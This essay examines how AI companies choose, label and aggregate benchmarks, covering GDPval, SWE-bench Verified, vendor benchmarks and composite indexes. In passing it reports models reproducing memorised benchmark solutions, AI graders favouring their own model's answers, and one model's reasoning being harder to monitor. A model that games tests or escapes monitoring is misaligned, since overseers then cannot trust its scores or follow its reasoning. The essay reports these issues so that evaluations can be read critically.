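Good results in a simulation also don't guarantee success with real customers. Futurism recounts that an earlier AI-run vending machine, which Andon Labs helped set up in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and went broke. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a report that Andon Labs' AI-run shop was losing money fast. At the time, the company was opening its platform for AI-run businesses to others.

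Its newest benchmark, Make Me a Million-Bench, uses that platform and real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. A model that spent nothing would therefore have won. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* results, Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost about $203 each.

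## Which benchmarks companies showed in their 2025 model releases

Companies choose which benchmark scores to include when they announce a model, much as Sam Altman picked the version of Vending-Bench that GPT-5.5 had won. Baack and colleagues catalogued the benchmarks in 2025 announcements and found that most appeared in only one company's. They conclude that companies use benchmarks more to tell a story about progress than to compare models. Companies also have more innocent reasons for reporting different benchmarks, which the study can only partly separate from marketing.

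### How the researchers collected the benchmarks

Baack and colleagues chose 11 model builders based on their performance on Chatbot Arena and their place among the "Notable Models" in Stanford University's AI Index. Seven were American or European, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four were Chinese. The researchers went through the announcements of 139 releases by hand and recorded every benchmark mentioned. They found 231 benchmarks, and 27 releases mentioned none. The researchers left out research papers and model cards, which describe a model's testing and risks in more detail, because they wanted to know what companies advertise to the public.

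They then sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories, such as coding, factuality and strategic planning, according to what each benchmark's makers said it measured. This let them compare that description with the label a company used. One researcher did the sorting and the others reviewed it, which is less reliable than having several people sort the benchmarks independently. The researchers acknowledge this, and that one year of data can't show longer trends.

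Their popularity ranking uses the formula

√(number of builders × number of releases)

The ranking scores each benchmark on both the number of companies that showed it and the number of releases it appeared in, which keeps companies that release dozens of models from dominating. A benchmark that nine companies showed in 16 releases scores 12, the same as one that two companies showed in 72 releases. The 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics exam came first, followed by GPQA Diamond and a programming test called LiveCodeBench.

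### Most benchmarks had one user

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one builder, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of releases. If companies chose their benchmarks independently, two releases picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time. For the tenth most common benchmark, which appeared in 24.5% of releases, this would happen about 6% of the time.

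Counting benchmarks somewhat overstates the problem for readers, who see the popular ones far more often than the rare ones. About three-quarters of the releases included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. The study also covers models that produce images, audio or video, which need their own tests. And 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so a second company had only a few months to adopt some of them. Still, customers comparing two models on a particular ability will often find that the companies tested it differently.

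### Who makes the benchmarks

People in industry made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and academics made up 39.0%. Among benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3% and the academic share 33.0%, and for those used by Western builders the industry share was 64.5%. Because these are shares of authors rather than benchmarks, one paper with hundreds of authors can outweigh dozens of papers with only a few.

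Thirty-six of the 231 benchmarks were made at least partly by a company that then tested its own model on them. OpenAI showed ten of its own. Nineteen of the 36 (52.8%) came out in 2025, which Baack and colleagues take as a sign that the practice is growing.

Companies may be showing their own benchmarks more often than they used to, but this comparison can't establish that. A company can use its own benchmark as soon as it is finished, whereas outsiders' benchmarks need time to get noticed. The newest benchmarks in any year's announcements will therefore include an unusually large share made by the companies themselves. Finding a trend would require the same count for announcements from 2023 or 2024.

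The study also dates SWE-bench Verified to 2025, but OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced it in August 2024. If the benchmark is one of the 19, the correct figure is 18 out of 36, or half. The correction would also make Humanity's Last Exam the most widely adopted benchmark of 2025.

### One test, several labels

LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that showed it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes put it under reasoning. Alibaba used headings such as "text", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

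Some of this labeling is harmless, since programming does take reasoning and "text" may only separate a group of results from those on images. But a reader who sees a high score for reasoning may expect the model to help with a legal argument, when it has only solved programming problems. The relabeling is the study's best evidence for its conclusion about storytelling, because no change to the test required a new label.

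The labels on general-knowledge tests are also loose. GPQA was designed for experiments on how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they can't easily check. Chemistry and physics make up 90% of GPQA Diamond, but companies present it as a test of general reasoning or knowledge. Two other popular tests, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, are meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a system that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Baack and colleagues object that the framework behind this term doesn't specify which adults or how many tasks.

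### No safety tests in the announcements

For example, none of the 231 benchmarks measured whether a model resists prompt injection or how it portrays race and gender. Companies usually report such results in model cards, which the study excluded, so this finding covers what they advertise, not what they test. It still matters because far more people read announcements than model cards.

At least one company has since changed its practice. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it included a table of six results under the heading "Alignment". OpenAI labelled four of the tests internal, and only one row had scores for other companies' models. That row was for a test of safety when operating a computer, on which Astra scored 2.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5% (lower is better). Safety scores can evidently help promote a model, but OpenAI also included an unflattering result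 in the same announcement, admitting that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Are there better explanations than marketing?

Saturation explains much of the turnover. A host on Epoch AI's podcast said most benchmarks now saturate within months, and very good ones might last a year or two. The study's data fit this well, since MMLU was the most popular benchmark among fully open-source models, which are mostly less capable, but only 35th among closed ones. Companies apparently stop showing a test once their models saturate it, but saturation doesn't explain why they replace it with so many different ones.

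New abilities also require new tests. All 12 of the strategic planning benchmarks came out in 2025, compared with 8 of the 51 for mathematics. There was little point in testing whether a model could plan a long task when no model could complete one. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that most benchmarks have covered narrow tasks such as fixing bugs or writing reports, so they can't show whether AI could take over a whole occupation.

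A company may also know its users' tasks better than an academic does, since it can see what they ask for. This is a good reason for it to make its own benchmarks but a weaker reason to trust them, because outsiders can't see the usage data and have to take the company's word that the tasks are typical.

All three explanations are compatible with marketing. The study didn't check whether companies tend to leave out benchmarks on which their models do badly, which would be a more direct test. An independent tester could do this by running every model on the 15 most popular benchmarks and comparing each company's rank on the ones it advertised with its rank on those it left out.

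OpenAI's Astra announcement reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. This contradicts the most cynical version of the argument, that companies publish only the results they win. But at least 9 of the announcement's 40 rows of results came from internal tests that nobody else can run. The study gives good evidence that announcements are a poor way to compare models, but much less evidence about why companies choose the benchmarks they do.

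### GDPval, where a rival came first

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. They used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were.

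Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and kept the others private. An estimate put the cost of reviewing the tasks at more than $500,000.

The graders were professionals from the same occupation. They compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, which is only moderate because picking winners at random would produce 50% agreement.

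Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. The paper lists GPT-5 at 39.0%, but in a table that is supposed to count only outright wins, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. If they are, Claude led by 8.6 points. With 220 tasks, the standard error of that gap is at most about 4.7 points, so the lead was probably not just luck. Claude came first in eight of the nine sectors, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*.

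OpenAI deserves credit for saying in its GDPval launch post that a rival's model had won. But it also stood to gain from the message that AI was approaching expert quality, whichever model came first. Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* called GDPval one of OpenAI's most straightforward attempts to justify its models' financial viability.

Appearance may have influenced the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude excelled at formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy. On plain text, Claude won only 14% of the time and GPT-5 22%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude's win rate was 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Plain-text tasks come from different occupations, which could also explain the gap. Good slides are also part of many people's jobs, so a grader may be right to prefer them.

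### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times

OpenAI said in its launch post that models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts, and noted that this counted only the model's running time and fees. The paper has a more useful calculation, in which someone tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough.

An expert needed 404 minutes for an average task. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, so it needed about 4.5 minutes, but checking its work took 109. With a win rate of 39%, the expert would have to redo the task 61% of the time. The expected total is

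4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

and 404/360 is 1.12. The speed-up therefore falls from 90 times to 1.12 times, and the saving in cost from 474 times to 1.18 times. With GPT-4o, the expert would have finished sooner without the model.

This calculation is slightly unfavorable to the models, because it assumes that nobody checks the human's work and that an expert starts from scratch whenever the model's answer loses. In a separate review of GPT-5's losing answers, reviewers most often judged the work acceptable but worse than the human's. But the calculation also leaves out the harm from disastrous answers. Reviewers judged about 3% of the losing answers to be catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

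Real work is also less clearly specified than GDPval's tasks. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, which left more for the model to work out.

### GDPval after the launch

GDPval was mostly well received. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* presented it as an answer to older tests that were saturated or covered only a small part of people's work. In *Import AI 429*, Clark (2025) wrote "This is not normal!" and predicted extremely strange effects on the economy. He co-founded Anthropic, whose model had just ranked first on GDPval. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the GDPval paper (Patwardhan et al., 2026). A comparison described in *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* found that GDPval covered 47.8% of work activities, more than any other benchmark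 it examined.

Scores rose quickly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The review also found signs that the benchmark was becoming outdated. More than half of the tasks depend on web research, and about 5% involve future periods that have since passed. One task is to forecast the energy market for the first half of 2025, which a model can now look up.

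OpenAI has an advantage on GDPval, its own benchmark, because it has all 1,320 tasks, while other companies can train their models only on the 220 public ones. OpenAI reported that it gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval score would improve, and it did. FrontierMath has a similar problem, though OpenAI's ownership of GDPval is public knowledge.

OpenAI also offers an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agrees with human graders 66% of the time, but less often on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers, and they still recommend human graders.

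The data vendor Mercor has since written its own extension of GDPval and published scores on both sets:

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

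Fable 5 ranks last on the public tasks and first on Mercor's. Harder tasks alone would probably leave the models in roughly the same order. The reversal suggests that some companies may have tuned their models to the public tasks, though the two sets could also differ in subject matter or grading. Mercor also benefits if models look less capable than their public scores suggest.

The GPT-6 Astra announcement, a year after GDPval's launch, included no GDPval score. Saturation is a likely reason, since public scores were already in the mid-80s. Paying experts to grade each new model is also expensive.

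### OpenAI gives up on SWE-bench Verified

Companies reported SWE-bench Verified for longer. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Those 500 problems make up SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard item in model announcements and ranked seventh in Baack and colleagues' list.

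On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. Progress had also slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report. For another, the tests covered three bugs, but the report described only one.

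The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a good model kept failing. Problems chosen this way will contain an unusual number of errors, as with Humanity's Last Exam. But if all 82 problems were impossible, a model could score at most 418 out of 500 (83.6%) without cheating, and the record was already within three points of that.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which were worth 6.2 points. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details of a later version of the software, in which the required setting existed. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models for memorized material over 15 rounds of questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini could reproduce the fix when given only a problem's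 identification number.

GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples are convincing, but OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so nobody can correct past scores for memorisation.

OpenAI's evidence implicated its own model as well as its competitors', and OpenAI had helped to make the benchmark it was criticising. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now also labels the benchmark "Flawed". This makes it less likely that OpenAI dropped the benchmark simply because it was losing on it. But the timing was still convenient, because OpenAI had used the benchmark in its announcements for as long as scores were rising quickly.

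OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Less than seven months later, the Astra announcement included neither SWE-bench Pro nor the older version. Its coding table listed Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, FrontierCode and an internal test of database work, so readers would need another source to compare Astra with a 2025 model on the same programming problems.

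### Data vendors that publish benchmarks

Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI are data vendors that also publish benchmarks, so a low score on their tests can bring them customers. Sacra's *Mercor turns hiring engine into benchmarking* describes how Mercor can use the system that screens lawyers, bankers and doctors for jobs to define good work, score models against that standard and produce training data to improve them.

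Mercor launched its first benchmark, APEX, on 1 October 2025, six days after GDPval. The post *Introducing APEX* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) called it "first-of-its-kind" but mentioned GDPval as a related project. Mercor's later APEX-Agents and Scale AI's Remote Labor Index also test professional work. The table uses Brand and Burnham's figures from February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
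|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety | Mercor | OpenAI |
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Public tasks | 10 | 480 | 220 |
| Average time for a human | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The Remote Labor Index has the most realistic tasks of the three, because they are past projects from the freelancing site Upwork. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds. Scores were low at launch partly because the setup gave models only an hour and little of the software they needed. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety later extended the time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the tasks themselves, although Scale AI also benefited from low scores.

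The low scores on Mercor's APEX-Agents are harder to interpret. Mercor used AI models to help make the tasks more difficult, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how much less like ordinary office work this made them. They also suspect that models score lower because many of the 79 tools Mercor gives them are unfamiliar versions of programs they already know how to use. But Mercor also fills each task's folders with irrelevant files, which is closer to a real office than GDPval's neat instructions.

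Mercor (2026) revised APEX-Agents in September. It moved some of the necessary information from the instructions to places such as old emails, which makes the tasks harder and more realistic. It also changed the AI judge so that a model no longer gets credit for "scattergunning", or offering many answers in the hope that one is right. Mercor's staff labelled 1,407 grading decisions by hand to improve the new judge. This validation is useful, and a company with money and a commercial interest in benchmarks can afford more of it than most academics.

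Vendors are open about who makes their benchmarks. Mercor also names its partners, such as Harvey, a legal AI company that helped build a test of 1,749 legal tasks. But on the leaderboard for its version of GDPval, Mercor ranks models from Anthropic, xAI and Google without stating whether any of these companies buys its data. One line beside each score would be enough to disclose this. Readers need the information to judge the ranking, because a customer may have trained its model on tasks by the same experts who wrote the test.

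## Indexes that combine many benchmarks into one number

A customer comparing two models will seldom find the same tests in both companies' announcements, since most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted had only one user. An index addresses this by combining the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. The best known is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, whose rankings developers and business customers watch closely, according to VentureBeat. In August 2026, Willison (2026) called a small Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 27B, "truly astonishing" because it scored 52 on the index, one point less than a model about 28 times its size.

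### Nine tests in one average

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on 27 October. The score is a weighted average of nine tests, in four groups that each count for a quarter.

| Group | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office routines across several apps | 657 | 5% |
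| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to open-source programs | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Do research tasks by typing commands | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without guessing | 3,000 | 15% |
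| | HLE-Diamond | Answer refined questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 | 10% |

Artificial Analysis made two of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of the score. The makers of the other seven include the software companies Zapier (AutomationBench) and Cognition (FrontierCode), and the data vendor Surge AI (GDP.pdf). Artificial Analysis runs all nine tests under standard conditions, which removes many of the differences in set-up that make companies' own figures hard to compare.

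AI models do much of the grading. AA-Briefcase uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as graders, to limit any bias a grader has towards its own model family. The choice of grader usually has little effect on scores. When Artificial Analysis replaced some of its automatic graders in August 2026, most index scores moved by less than a point, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

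At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. Applying Miller's method to the task counts in the table gives a standard error of roughly 1.5 points for a leading model's score, even with AA-Briefcase left out. Most of this error comes from the coding and science tests, which make up half of the index but have only 308 tasks between them. Luck could therefore easily account for the order of the top two models, which are one point apart.

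The company offers other products besides its public rankings, including a model recommender and a data platform. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has invested in the company. It does not appear to have published how much of its income comes from the companies it ranks.

### A year of new versions

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index as models master them. In January 2026, version 4 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which companies had long cited in their marketing. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September because it was saturated. Version 5 removed three more tests, including a version of GDPval.

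Saturation does not explain every removal. The blogger datamager estimated in August that SciCode, a programming test, would keep distinguishing the leading models past 2028, but version 5 dropped it too.

Artificial Analysis also wants to stop companies from tuning their models to its tests, so in September it doubled the weight of private test sets to 40%. In version 5, tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index. This secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, as it does with FrontierMath.

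The physics test started with 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Like the selection rule for Humanity's Last Exam, this can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. That share can't be very large here, since GPT-6 Astra solves 72% of the remaining questions.

When an index adopts harder tests, every model's score falls, so the scores can't show progress over time. datamager notes that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later, although the models had clearly improved. For this reason, Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models on one continuous scale.

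New tests also change the gaps between models' scores. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its maker had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

### How the weights can decide the winner

An average needs weights, and there is no neutral way to choose them. The following table uses two invented models.

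| | Coding | Science | Office work | Index, equal weights | Index, half on coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 35 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 50 | 46.7 | 45.0 |

Model B ranks first if the three abilities count equally, but model A ranks first on the same scores if coding counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. Both sets of weights are reasonable.

Something similar seems to have happened in the real index. On 28 September 2026, Artificial Analysis announced in a headline that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached second place, which put it level with or ahead of GPT-6 Astra. A month later, under version 5, Astra was second and Sonnet 5.5 was not in the top three. New tests are the most likely reason, though a rerun of either model could also have contributed.

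Some of an index's weighting is hard to see because it comes from how scores are converted. AA-Briefcase, which has a published weight of 15%, produces a chess-style rating that Artificial Analysis converts to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 percentage points on that test and 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled both figures without changing the published weight.

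An average also hides a model's strengths. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but Raschka's breakdown shows 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The knowledge work score is more useful to a firm that only wants help with office documents. Because different users need different weights, Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% of the weight to office tasks and 25% to business knowledge.

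### Epoch AI's common scale

A simple average works only if every model takes every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to compare models that have never taken the same one. They adapted a method from school examinations, where pupils who sit different papers still need comparable marks. Their formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

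score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI now uses this formula for its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with 150 points should score

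1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%

On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, the same model should score 59%. The formula can also convert a score into a capability. If one model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and another scores 59% on WeirdML, both have a capability of about 150, although they have no test in common.

A program estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together with the models' capabilities by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks on a common scale. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about 19% of the possible combinations. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

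The single scale reproduces individual results fairly well. It explains 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also compared it with an outside measure, the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, while the median individual benchmark explained 62%. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks removes some of their noise.

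Combining benchmarks doesn't remove mistakes that many of them share. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that some of the benchmarks in it have high error rates. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. If several teams launched near-copies of a popular test, that would also give the test more influence, so proliferation can distort an index without anyone choosing the weights.

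When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the results give little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates its difficulty. Google DeepMind paid for the study and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but the code is public.

### Do new benchmarks add information?

One number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Human intelligence tests show the same pattern, and psychologists call what the tests share a general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews earlier attempts to measure this factor in AI. Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models and found that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues put the figure at about 80%, using 77 models and seven benchmarks.

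Between a fifth and a third of the variation remains. Some of that is noise, but much of it follows a pattern. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, two more factors explained most of what remained. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, using nearly the same data as Ho and colleagues, found a second factor. He named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models tend to be strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics.

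Given these figures, another general test of knowledge or reasoning will probably add little to what people know about a model. A new benchmark can still be useful if it is hard enough to separate models that older tests cannot, or measures an ability outside the general factor. A held-out benchmark can also expose models that were trained on the public ones.

The general factor probably matters less among the leading models than these studies imply. The samples mixed small models with very large ones, and such large differences in overall ability make all the tests seem to measure the same thing. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues included models with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and others with 530 billion. Specialisation is easier to see among the models that compete for first place. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine tests in version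 5, and five other models shared first place on the remaining six.

Kearns, who also worked on the audit of 445 benchmark papers, suspects that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so almost all scores rise together. This creates a problem for construct validity, because two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a history quiz. If all three correlate equally well, their scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

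Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its abilities, which in turn affect its scores, and which allows for measurement error. On results from a leaderboard of downloadable models, it fitted the data better than the standard factor method did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It was also more accurate than a rival method based on size at predicting scores on benchmarks he had left out. He concludes that benchmark results can reveal distinct abilities if the analysis accounts for size.

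That is encouraging for benchmark makers, but model size probably doesn't fully explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, it explained only about 25% of the variation. Companies often keep the size of their best models secret, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis on the models people most want to compare.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when the scores themselves are wrong. If 15% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that solves 80% of the sound questions will score only 68%, and one that solves 70% will score only 59.5%, but the better model will still rank first.

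ImageNet provides some evidence for this. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but their ranking stayed much the same.

In Hardt's view, rankings were also enough to drive progress. Researchers choosing which of two methods to develop further only needed to know which worked better, and they could learn that from ImageNet despite its flaws. This is plausible, but nobody can test whether AI would have progressed faster with better benchmarks.

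A flaw preserves the ranking of models only if it affects them all about equally. Contamination doesn't affect them equally, because some companies may train on the test and others may not. On Mercor's extension of GDPval, the model that had ranked last of five on the public tasks came first. Hardt himself has raised a version of this objection. He, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner warn in a paper that training for the tested task confounds comparisons, and they propose giving every model the same preparation before the test.

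His argument also works better for one benchmark than for an index. Each of the nine tests in version 5 may rank the models correctly for its own kind of task, but the rankings differ, so the final order depends on the weights. Some decisions also need an absolute figure. A hospital has to know how often a model gets a dose wrong, because even the best of ten models may be unsafe.

### What is a point worth?

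A point on an index doesn't represent a fixed amount of improvement. A rise from 40 to 50 may take much less improvement than a rise from 50 to 60 if the makers happened to include many tasks of middling difficulty. It is therefore risky to infer from index scores that progress has sped up, or that models are halfway to some goal. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that aggregate scores aren't estimates of capability at all, since they depend on the benchmark as well as on the system.

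Epoch AI's points have a clearer meaning because, on any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML. But this holds only as far as the formula fits the benchmark results, and the scale depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI collects. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is set by convention, like the 100 degrees Celsius between the freezing and boiling points of water.

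Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a given capability score means. They suggest describing progress in terms of familiar models, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or converting scores into the length of task that a model can complete. Task length is measured in hours of human work, which is a real unit, and by this conversion the length that leading models can handle doubles every four or five months. But Ho and colleagues call these interpretations fairly speculative, and the conversion could fail for models far beyond those used to fit it.

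### A model or a service?

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in first place with 60 points, but labelled the entry "with Opus 4.8 fallback". Safeguards passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56 on its own. The entry was part of a dispute over whether an index should compare single models with services that route requests between several.

Such a service arguably belongs in an index because customers buy it as a whole and receive its answers, whichever model writes them. Researchers who want to know what one model can do have good reason to object. Here, the fallback probably made little difference. If it handled 10% of the questions and did as well on them as it did on average, Fable 5 alone would have scored 60.4. The fallback could have handled a larger share on tests with many of the biology or computer security questions that safeguards tend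 to catch.

Routing becomes a bigger problem when a service picks the best model for each kind of question. In version 5, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 11 on the physics test. A service that sent those two tests to Astra and the rest to Opus 5.5 would gain 1.7 points over Opus 5.5 alone (0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 11). That would bring its score to almost 60 and put it in first place, even though no one had trained a better model.

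Clear labels solve most of this. Artificial Analysis still marks later Fable models "Default Fallback" in its list of evaluations. It also labels the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering. That label matters even more, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much.

### Is a place in an index a prize?

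Inclusion in a well-known index should be valuable to a benchmark maker. Wei advised makers to offer to run their benchmark on other people's models, and an index's operators do this for them whenever a company releases a new model. The operators also need a steady supply of hard tests. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that the methods for raising scores are much clearer than those for creating meaningful benchmarks, so a maker with a good new test has something scarce to offer.

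There is no good evidence that benchmark makers compete for inclusion, pay for it or design their benchmarks to obtain it. A few arrangements do show how close makers and index publishers can be. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on the same day as version 5 of the index, which gave the benchmark the joint-highest weight before outsiders had time to examine it. In September, Artificial Analysis launched a separate cyber defence index that uses open benchmarks and others contributed by partners. IBM and Nvidia were among the launch partners. Artificial Analysis later helped Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks, launch its own benchmark. None of this is improper in itself, since partners can supply expertise and realistic tasks.

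If inclusion in an index does become something benchmark makers compete for, the effects will depend on what the index operators select for. Artificial Analysis favours private questions and difficult tasks, and it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined version. Those preferences could push makers to validate their benchmarks better, though a preference for low scores could also reward benchmarks with wrong answer keys, since these errors lower scores. Researchers could test whether inclusion brings a benchmark more attention by tracking how often companies cite it before and after it enters an index, and comparing it with similar benchmarks that the index left out.
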